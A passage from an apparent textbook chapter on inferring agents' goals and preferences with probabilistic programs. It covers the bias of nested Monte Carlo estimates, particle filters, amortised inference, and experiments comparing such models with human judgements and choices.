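With exact expected utilities, cautious Tom goes to the French restaurant with probability 0.89. Suppose the program instead imagines M meals at a restaurant and uses their average utility:

```
var M = 10;

Infer({ method: 'SMC', particles: 10000, model() {
  var place = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  var imagined = repeat(M, function() { return utility[meal(place)]; });
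  factor(sum(imagined) / M);              // alpha = 1
  return place;
}});
```

Each of the 10,000 runs is an outer sample, and the M meals within it are inner samples. With a very large number of outer samples, the answer depends on M:

| Meals imagined per run (M) | Probability of French |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.88 |
| Exact expectation | 0.89 |

With M = 1, this is the earlier program that skipped the average. Taking more outer samples doesn't correct the error. With M = 2, repeated long runs will all return 0.45, and a modeller may mistake their close agreement for accuracy.

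The average of M meals is an unbiased estimate, but softmax takes its exponential, which is too high on average. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Its mean is 1, and e^1 is 2.72, but the mean of e^0 and e^2 is 4.19, because the high estimate adds more weight than the low one removes. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that any function that curves upwards produces such an overestimate, whatever the number of outer samples.

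For a fairly large M, the logarithm of a restaurant's average weight is approximately

α × EU + α² × Var / (2M)

where Var is the variance of the utility of a meal there. The extra term favours risky options. The variance is 44.2 at the Italian restaurant and 12.5 at the French one, so sampling lowers the log-odds of French food from 2.1 to about 2.1 − 15.8/M. Because the term contains α², an agent with ten times the α needs a hundred times as many inner samples for the same error in the log-odds.

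The bias also affects what an observer infers about Tom. If Tom eats Italian, an exact observer who started from even odds becomes 88 per cent sure that he is a thrill-seeker. An observer who computes Tom's choices with M = 2 becomes only 63 per cent sure, because in that program even a cautious Tom often eats Italian. The modeller wants M to have no influence, since it describes only the computation, unlike the number of imagined outcomes in the earlier example of John and the mountain, which was part of the model of John.

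### Dividing a computing budget

Let N be the number of outer samples, so that the total number of inner samples is T = N × M. Rainforth and his co-authors measure the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true answer. How fast it falls depends on the function that the program applies to the inner estimate:

| Function applied to the inner estimate | Error shrinks like | Best split | Error in terms of T |
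|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) | 1/N + 1/M | N ∝ M | 1/T^(1/2) |
| Also continuously differentiable, with bounded curvature | 1/N + 1/M² | N ∝ M² | 1/T^(2/3) |
| No nesting | 1/N | – | 1/T |

The quantities involved must also have finite variance. Tom meets the conditions in the middle row because his utilities lie between −10 and 8, and the exponential has bounded slope and curvature over a bounded range. A hard threshold, such as "go if the estimate is above 5", is not even Lipschitz, but convergence is still possible if estimates rarely fall right at the threshold.

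The 1/M² term shrinks only if M grows, but if M grows too fast, too few outer samples remain. With N ∝ M², a modeller who can draw eight times as many samples would double M and quadruple N.

These proportions hold only for large budgets and don't specify the constants. With a million imagined meals, the modeller could take 10,000 outer samples of 100 meals each. The estimate of Tom's probability would then be about 0.016 too low, with a random error of about 0.003. With 1,000 outer samples of 1,000 meals each, the bias falls to about 0.0015 and the random error rises to about 0.006, so the overall error is smaller. Rainforth and colleagues found something similar in a test problem with a known answer. In the long run N should grow like T^0.67, but the best choice was about T^0.5 for a thousand samples and T^0.6 for ten million.

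Each extra layer of nesting slows convergence. With D layers of inner queries and smooth functions, the best mean squared error from T samples shrinks like 1/T^(2/(D+2)). Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many samples without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one layer of inner queries, and 10,000 times with two.

This loss of accuracy can be avoided when the outer query has only a few cases. Tom has two restaurants, so the modeller can simulate half a million meals at each, compute the two averages and apply softmax once. With the same million meals in total, the error in his choice probability is then about 0.001. Rainforth and colleagues prove that this method restores the ordinary 1/N rate whenever the number of cases is finite. For an agent with a short list of states and actions, it is usually better to estimate each expected utility once and store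 it than to re-estimate it in every run.

A programming language can hide the problem by setting M automatically. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, tested Anglican, a probabilistic language built on Clojure, and found that its default behaviour was equivalent to drawing two inner samples per call. On a small test model, the output was close to what the program would have produced if it had ignored the evidence in the inner query.

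His remedy is to use more inner samples as the run proceeds. The n-th outer sample uses √n inner samples, with a minimum equal to the cube root of the smallest total budget the modeller expects to use (100 for a budget of a million). The program never revisits earlier outer samples, which keep their cruder estimates. For the same total budget, this scheme eventually has a lower variance than a fixed allocation and at most twice the bias. On the test model, its results were indistinguishable from those of a large reference run.

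Some nested estimates cause no bias. If the outer query multiplies a run's weight by an unbiased estimate, without first exponentiating the estimate or dividing by it, the errors average out. Rainforth shows that this kind of nesting is correct for any fixed M. Some of the methods below rely on this.

### Following a plan as it unfolds

An observer who watches someone act can avoid computing a full plan for every possible goal. A *particle filter* keeps a collection of weighted guesses, or particles, and updates them as evidence arrives. In the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose agents search for a plan until a random budget runs out, each particle contains a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each observed move, the program does the following:

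1. It extends any plan that doesn't yet cover the present moment, by running the agent's limited search from there.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation under that plan.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it *resamples*, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones.
4. It may then *rejuvenate* the particles by proposing a goal that looks close to the agent's current position, or a new plan from about the time when the old one went wrong.

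Their tests used ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation. The comparison method was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which needs the value of every state for each goal and approximates these values by repeated updating. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the route, and the average computing time per step:

| Domain | Possible goals | States | Particle filter | Comparison method |
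|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) |
| Building words from blocks | 5 | about 10^5 | 0.91 (4.2 s) | 0.56 (64 s) |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | about 10^30 | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) |

In the smallest world the filter was slower and less accurate than the comparison method. In the gem and intrusion domains the comparison method did no better than guessing, mainly because its values had not converged. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focused its computation on the states in the observed routes, which a real observer could not know in advance, it scored 0.86, 0.80, 0.96 and 1.00. The filter's advantage in the larger worlds therefore comes mostly from avoiding computation.

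A particle filter fails when no particle resembles what the agent is doing. Suppose one in twenty random plans for the true goal would match the observed route. With ten particles for that goal, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them matches, and the filter may then favour a wrong goal very confidently. With a hundred particles, the chance is 0.6 per cent. The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four equal weights give 4, but weights of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06, which means the filter is effectively relying on one particle. Resampling evens out the weights but can't bring back a goal that the filter has dropped, so the method includes rejuvenation.

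The filter's accuracy also depends on its assumptions about the agent. When the simulated agents in the gem domain gave up searching much sooner than the filter assumed, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.53. In the block domain, it fell from 0.87 to 0.43 when the agents used a cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. Some of this loss is unavoidable because such agents behave more randomly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered only short lists of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the fixed list with goals proposed from the observed moves. For example, if someone stacks the letter i on the letter n, the program may propose "pink" as the word they are building, and the filter then tests that guess against later moves. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies a particle filter to a robot that helps a person whose goals may change. Each particle is a possible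 goal. After each human action, the robot updates the particles' weights by Bayes' rule and takes the one with the highest weight as its current best guess.

Another way to improve a filter is to compute part of the problem with exact formulas and use particles only for the rest, which reduces the number of particles needed. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025) do this in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*. Their method works because they assume that the agent steers towards its goal by a known control rule, and in their experiments inference is fast and accurate for agents that follow this rule. They also derive a lower bound on the distance between the filter's estimate and the true distribution, which can prove that the estimate is poor but not that it is good.

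### Planners that give no probabilities

A modeller may want to model the agent with an existing route planner from robotics or a video game. Such a planner can produce a random route to any goal, but it usually can't give the probability of a particular route, because thousands of internal random choices could have produced it.

Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017) adapt the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to this case in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*. The standard algorithm starts with one guess, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it at random with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two guesses' probabilities. Over enough repetitions, the algorithm visits each guess in proportion to its posterior probability.

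Their simpler version, *cascading resimulation*, reruns the planner whenever it proposes a new goal. The unknown probability of the new route then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels, leaving how well the new route matches the observations. In their test, a simulated drone flew past the bottom of an enclosure. When the enclosure had an opening there, the program inferred a goal outside, since a drone heading inside could have used it. When they closed the opening, the same flight no longer looked like a detour, and a goal inside became fairly probable.

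Resimulation works badly if the planner rarely reproduces anything like the observed route. The alternative, *nested inference*, estimates the missing probability. An auxiliary program guesses K sets of internal choices that could have produced the route, and averages

p(choices, route | goal) / q(choices | route, goal)

where q is the probability with which the auxiliary program makes that guess. The average is an unbiased estimate of p(route | goal), and the acceptance ratio uses it directly, so the algorithm converges to the correct posterior even with K = 1. It differs from sampled Tom because nothing takes the exponential of the estimate.

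Cusumano-Towner and his co-authors tested this version by giving the drone a planner that might send it to a random waypoint first. They trained a neural network on 10,000 simulated flights to predict the waypoint from the route. With this network, the algorithm took a median of 115 milliseconds to produce each accurate sample of the drone's goal. Two versions that chose waypoints without using the route were still inaccurate after similar running times, judged by their samples' distance from gold-standard samples.

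Cascading resimulation was enough to estimate, from a video of two people walking among tables, whether they were heading for the same place. It gave a probability of 0.63 after a short stretch of the video and 0.82 after a longer one. Each estimate used 60 separate chains of 200 proposals, so the sampling error is roughly 0.05 or 0.06. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their examples as quite preliminary.

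When these algorithms fail, they reject nearly every proposal and the guess hardly changes. A single stuck chain may look stable, so it is safer to start several from different goals and check whether they end up in the same places.

### A chase through Bremen

*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) simulates a pursuit on a map of Bremen. A chaser tries to spot a runner without knowing where the runner starts or is going. The runner knows where the chaser is now, but not where the chaser will go.

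At each step, the program samples K routes for the chaser and, for each of them, L routes for the runner. It gives more weight to runner routes that stay out of sight of an imagined naive chaser. It then weights each chaser route by averaging exp(α × number of steps in which the runner is visible) over its L runner routes, taking the runner routes' weights into account. The chaser takes one step along a route drawn in proportion to its weight, and the program repeats the process from the new position.

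A chaser who expected a naive runner caught a naive runner in 49 of 50 simulations, but an evasive runner in only 18. A chaser who expected evasion caught the evasive runner in 28 and the naive one still in 49. The standard error of the difference between 18 and 28 catches is about five, so it would take more simulations to show how much the deeper reasoning helps.

Seaman and colleagues also compared ways of splitting a fixed total of K × L = 2,048 samples. They measured effective sample size and how much the weights varied between runs. Using more runner routes for each chaser route made the weights more reliable up to a point, but the results became less robust with only 16 chaser routes.

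The averaging is unbiased for any L, because the program averages the exponentials instead of taking the exponential of an average. But this also changes the agent back into the M = 1 program, and a larger L only computes that program's answer more precisely. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* makes the same objection to this method as to the Alice who conditions on meeting Bob. If Alice instead wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first bar 55 per cent of the time, she should always go to the second. This method sends her there only 55 per cent of the time, so she avoids him on 50.5 per cent of evenings instead of 55.

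Seaman and colleagues distinguish the two calculations, and their chaser behaves sensibly in the simulations. But effective sample size measures how well the samples represent the program's distribution, so it can't show whether the program describes the right agent.

### Training a network to do the inference

If an observer has to solve similar inner problems millions of times, it may be worth training a neural network on many examples beforehand. Researchers call this *amortised* inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

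Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, replace the inner problem with a neural network. Their agents choose a continuous action, such as a movement, based on uncertain perception. The network learns to give the agent's action for a wide range of perceptual noise, prior beliefs and costs. Because the network is differentiable, the observer can use gradients to explore which parameters fit the recorded behaviour. On simulated data, the inferred distributions closely matched exact ones where formulas exist, and were close to the true parameters elsewhere.

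*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) uses neural networks to propose good guesses at each level of agents' reasoning about one another. In two domains, one of which involved predicting what drivers would do, this greatly reduced computation and kept accuracy similar to that of conventional methods.

A poor network causes different problems in these two roles. If it only proposes guesses and the program corrects their weights, inference takes longer, and low acceptance rates or uneven weights are signs of the problem. If it replaces the inner calculation, its results can be wrong with no such sign. Its errors are likely to be largest for kinds of agent that were rare or absent in training, and more sampling in the outer query will not reduce them.

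### Checks a modeller can run

The most direct check is to shrink the problem until enumeration is possible, then compare the approximate choice probabilities with the exact ones. The small case has to include risk, since the bias disappears when outcomes are certain and mostly cancels when the options have equal variances. The restaurant example is a good test because its options differ in both mean and variance. For a trained network, the comparison should include parameters at the edges of the training range.

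On the full problem, the modeller can check whether M is large enough by doubling it, using enough outer samples to keep random error small. For Tom, going from M = 10 to M = 20 raises the estimated probability of French food from 0.72 to 0.80, so M = 10 was too low. Since the bias is roughly proportional to 1/M, the modeller can also extrapolate by doubling the second result and subtracting the first, which gives 0.89. This works only once M is reasonably large, and the same calculation with M = 1 and M = 2 gives 0.52. For a particle filter, the corresponding check is to double the number of particles and repeat the run with different random seeds.

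Finally, the modeller can simulate agents with known parameters and see whether the observer recovers them. The simulated choices should come from an exact method or a much larger M than the observer uses. If the modeller uses the same approximation to generate the data and to interpret them, its errors can cancel and the test may pass despite them. For example, under exact inference, Tom with α = 1 eats French food 89 per cent of the time. In a program with M = 10, no positive α makes cautious Tom do so more than about 72 per cent of the time, so an observer using that program could not reproduce his behaviour. If the data were also simulated at M = 10, the observer would fit them well and the test would not reveal the error.

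Recovering one agent correctly proves little, so it is better to test the inference on a few hundred agents drawn from the prior. If the inference is sound, the observer's 90 per cent intervals should contain the true value for about 90 per cent of them. If the intervals contain it much less often, they are too narrow or in the wrong place, and checking which agents they miss often helps to locate the fault. Noisy, risk-taking or very patient agents are worth checking, since a small M, a short search or a network with little training is most likely to give wrong results for them.

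## Testing the models against people

An inference method that recovers simulated agents may still be wrong about people, because people may not choose like any agent a modeller has written. Researchers can test a model on people by checking whether it explains behaviour as human observers do, or whether it predicts what people themselves choose. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if most people wrongly attribute procrastination to laziness, a good model of observers should reproduce that mistake, even though it would be a flaw in a model of procrastinators.

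### Explaining the restaurant routes

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments of the first kind, using their street map of donut shops and a vegetarian cafe. In the first experiment, one group judged the route that heads for the cafe but ends in a donut shop, and another judged the long route that avoids the donuts. The 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes in which it seemed to prefer the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the route ending in a donut shop, and avoiding temptation scored highest for the long route. Explanations such as wanting variety or liking long walks scored lower.

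The two earlier episodes made temptation an easy explanation to accept. The second experiment left them out and didn't tell participants whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. This time 31 people explained the first route in their own words and 40 explained the second. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four types and gave each a definition in the model:

| Explanation | Definition in the model |
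|---|---|
| The agent didn't know that the nearer donut shop was open | It gave this a probability below 0.15 |
| The agent wrongly thought that the noodle shop was open | It gave this a probability above 0.85 |
| The agent liked the second donut shop better | The second shop has a higher utility |
| The agent gave in to temptation or avoided it | The agent is Naive or Sophisticated |

The researchers scored each explanation by how probable it made the observed route. For both routes, the model and the participants agreed on which three of the four explanations scored highest, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. Agreeing on the top three only requires agreeing on which comes last, which would happen by chance one time in four for each route. The content of the participants' answers is better evidence, because few fell outside the four types of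 explanation and one person wrote, without prompting, that "the temptation was too much to fight".

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes in which the agent goes to a donut shop twice and to the cafe once, by the long route. 54 per cent said that the agent preferred the cafe, and the model gave that preference a probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority agreeing with the model, but the majority is only 27 people, and their 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points includes 50 per cent. That interval also looks too narrow, because 7 points is about one standard error for 50 independent answers. A simple binomial 95 per cent interval would be about 14 points either way, from 40 to 68 per cent.

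The two figures also measure different things. If all 50 people had thought the cafe 59 per cent likely and named the more likely restaurant, all 50 would have said the cafe. People who were guessing would also have split nearly evenly. The result is still evidence against the idea that observers just name the restaurant the agent visits most, because nearly everyone would then have said donuts.

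This agreement doesn't show that the inferred preferences are right. The agents on the map were drawings, so they had no actual preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard because they assume that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations. But no observer could tell Ann from Ben by watching them at the gym, because the two always make the same choices. And if observers share a mistaken assumption, a model with the same assumption built in will score better than one without it. Evans and colleagues name two priorities for further work, an alternative to human judgement as the standard and more realistic settings.

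### Lost keys and misspelled words

People also have to infer the goals of others who plan badly. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) started from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent, which stops searching for a plan when its budget runs out. They added two other kinds of mistake, so the agent could also briefly confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it didn't intend. Participants watched an animated agent and, at each pause, chose the goal or goals they thought most likely. They earned points for giving a high probability to the true goal.

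In one task, the agent wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. On one route, as in the earlier example, it wastes its key on the first door to the red gem. As soon as the door opened, participants and the model both inferred that it wanted the red gem. A softmax model instead shifted towards the yellow gem as the likely goal, because the agent could still reach only that one without a key. In the other task, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", participants inferred "pear", while the softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves from there.

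After exclusions, the gem task had 18 participants and the word task had 27. The correlation *r* between the model's probabilities and the average human judgement was 0.87 (± 0.04) for gems and 0.86 (± 0.02) for words, where 1 would be perfect linear agreement. Overall, the full model did better than the softmax planner and versions of the model with one kind of mistake removed.

Two simpler models did slightly better than the full model on routes with unintended actions in the gem task, and other models did slightly better on both planning mistakes and unintended actions in the word task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the planning mistakes in the word task were so brief that ordinary noise could explain them. They fitted each model's parameters to the same judgements they scored it on, which tends to favour a model with more parameters. However, the full model kept its overall lead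 across most of the parameter settings they tried.

Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake. When it had, participants noticed 81 per cent of the time in the gem task and 70 per cent in the word task. People can apparently infer a goal correctly without noticing the mistake they are allowing for. However, the experimenters designed the routes to contain these mistakes, so the results don't show how often people make them when they plan for themselves.

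### Agent models written by a language model

In these experiments, researchers wrote the agent's world by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, give most of that work to a language model that can also read images. Their system, LIRAS, works in four steps:

1. The language model turns a written description into a formal list of the objects, facts and actions in the world.
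2. It writes a description of the agent, including its possible goals and beliefs and what it can see.
3. It reads the pictures, one grid square at a time, and converts them into states, from which the system works out the agent's actions.
4. A separate program infers the agent's goals, beliefs or costs by inverse planning.

Ying and colleagues built LIRAS on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model from Google. If the generated code doesn't run, LIRAS discards it and tries again. The researchers compared LIRAS with Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and with a version of LIRAS in which the language model writes the code for the agent and its world, then does the inference itself.

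The tests included a student choosing between food trucks, an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain, and several versions of the gem task with different rules for the keys. The table gives the models' correlations with average human judgements. For the gem tasks, the last column gives the correlation between the average judgements of two halves of the participants.

| Judgement | LIRAS | Language model does the inference | o3 | Two halves of the participants |
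|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | – |
| Student's desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | – |
| Astronaut's rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |
| Astronaut's costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | – |
| Gems, one key per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gems, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gems, keys for another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
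| Gems, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Gemini on its own never scored above 0.50, and GPT-4o never above 0.40. The third column is the most informative comparison. The same language model wrote an agent and a world in the same way there, but it still scored far below LIRAS, so most of the improvement came from the inverse planning.

o3 scored higher than LIRAS on three of the nine judgements, although the paper's abstract claims that LIRAS does better in every domain. The two systems' 95 per cent intervals are clearly separate only for the student's beliefs and desires and the astronaut's rewards. All of the language models tested are now old, and newer ones might do better on the same pictures.

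LIRAS still has room to improve in the gem tasks. Ying and colleagues also report that it comes close to the highest score possible given the noise in the human data, because its correlations match those between the two halves of the participants. But the average of all participants is less noisy than the average of half. If two halves correlate at 0.78, a model that predicted people's true average judgement would score about 0.94 on average.

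The system assumes softmax agents who update their beliefs consistently, so these results provide no evidence about Naive discounters or agents with a limited budget. It also needs grid-based worlds and explicit rules. A language model could in principle write a biased agent too, but someone would have to check that it chose the right bias.

### A theory of mind as a programming language

Psychologists have long disagreed about what kind of thing a theory of mind is. Chandra and colleagues propose that it is like a specialised programming language, in which a person writes a short program to think about a particular situation. The theory's general principles are contained in what the language can express and what its statements mean. This would explain how one fixed theory can cover any number of people and any depth of reasoning. Their example is the language memo, whose compiler turns such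 models into array operations.

Chandra and colleagues use memo to describe how children's understanding of other people's beliefs develops. In a well-known test, a child finds a pencil in a candy box and has to guess what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Three-year-olds usually say a pencil. In memo, a programmer can use the `thinks` statement to give the friend a separate, false belief about the box. A smaller language, memo-junior, lacks `thinks` and `observes` but keeps `knows`. The closest model a programmer can write in memo-junior gives the friend direct access to the real contents, so the friend expects a pencil.

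memo-junior can still represent another person's desires. This fits an experiment in which young children who preferred crackers gave an adult broccoli after she had shown that she liked broccoli and disliked crackers. Chandra and colleagues also point out that `knows` is simpler to implement and runs faster than `thinks`. In 24 published memo models, it appears 87 times, compared with 43 for `thinks` and 39 for `observes`. They regard this as consistent with evidence that people understand knowledge before belief.

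The evidence from children is suggestive, but memo-junior fails the candy-box test because its designers removed the statement needed to pass it. The counts are weaker evidence, since they reflect how researchers program, and memo's designers added `knows` as shorthand for a common case. The proposal would be better supported if memo-junior predicted mistakes that nobody had yet looked for in children. Chandra and colleagues call their account a sketch and don't claim that memo is the best model of an adult's theory of mind.

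They also built a prototype in which a language model decides when a question needs this kind of reasoning. It writes a memo program when asked which university a traveller thinks his friend attends, given that the traveller bought a train ticket, and ordinary Python when asked which of two drives is shorter. The prototype shows that the parts can work together, but it doesn't test whether people think this way.

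In *Action understanding with presentational goals*, Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026) use memo to model how people judge agents who care about how others see them as well as about what they achieve. Their model gives an agent extra utility for changing what others believe about its social goals, whether it wants to look kind or hostile. The model matched participants' inferences better than alternatives based on features of the behaviour.

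### What people choose for themselves

Another memo study comes closer to the second test because its participants chose an action themselves. In *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to play a doctor explaining to a patient what caused their fatal disease. The cause was a virus, heavy drinking in youth, or both, and the doctor could mention either, both or neither. Some patients were at peace with their past choices, while others often worried about them. The patient had only days to live, so the explanation couldn't change the patient's later behaviour.

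The model chooses an explanation by softmax. An explanation gains utility if it makes the illness understandable and leaves the patient with accurate beliefs about its causes, and it loses utility if it causes regret. Collins and colleagues recruited 125 people and discarded the responses of 25 who failed a quiz. At the end, they asked participants whether they had considered the patient's temperament. About half said yes, and these "tactful" participants mentioned both causes 57 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the other, "candid" participants.

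With six parameters fitted separately to each group, the model explained 87 per cent of the variation in the tactful group's choices and 97 per cent in the candid group's. To test whether regret mattered, Collins and colleagues refitted the model with and without it to random subsets of the data. Removing regret reduced the share of variation explained from 84 to 58 per cent for the tactful group but left it at 96 per cent for the candid group. This is good evidence that the regret term captured something real in this experiment.

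The effect was much smaller in a repeat of the study with 120 people that replaced alcohol with milk. The full model explained 76 per cent of the variation in the tactful group's choices, and the model without regret explained 70 per cent, with overlapping intervals. People may expect less regret about milk, in which case including regret should improve the model less. The first study may also have overstated the effect.

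The doctor makes only one choice, in an imagined situation. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas tested their model of a limited planning budget on real sequences of choices by using it to predict moves in human chess games. A comparable test of discounting would fit Naive, Sophisticated and time-consistent agents to the same people's choices over several days, then compare how well each predicts choices left out of the fitting. Evans and colleagues collected no choices of this kind in their experiments, so their results can't show which type of agent people resemble most.

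Economists have plenty of evidence that the standard time-consistent model, exponential discounting, is inaccurate. In their 2018 review, Ericson and Laibson write that researchers now ask which other model best explains how people depart from it. They include preference reversals, procrastination and naivety among the well-documented patterns, but leave open why people underestimate their own procrastination. People may be naive about their focus on the present or overconfident about how much effort a task needs, or they may forget the task.

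The earlier ten-day task could help separate these causes. With a reward of 4.5, k = 2 and little noise, a Naive discounter works on day nine. A time-consistent person who remembers the task on only 30 per cent of days, and does it as soon as they remember, would finish by day four about three-quarters of the time. A daily reminder would make this person work on day one but wouldn't change what the Naive discounter does. A time-consistent person whose only error was underestimating the effort would also work on day one, because waiting lowers the reward.

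Even a very good fit can't identify the agent's type if the modeller is free to choose the utilities. In the gym program, for example, a Sophisticated agent makes the same choices as the Naive one if its utility for buying is 0.22 instead of −1, and a time-consistent agent with other utilities can match them too. All three would fit the data equally well. Field studies face the same difficulty.

An experimenter can set the payoffs, but money is a poor choice. Ericson and Laibson quote a 1928 argument by Frank Ramsey. If someone can borrow and lend at 5 per cent a year, they should take a later payment whenever it grows faster than that, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against it and spend the money now. Their choices between payments then depend on the interest rate they face, not on their k. Food or unpleasant work would make a better test, since people care about when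 they experience it. But people can also shift some effort and consumption between days, and Ericson and Laibson list how much this affects measured discount rates as another open question.
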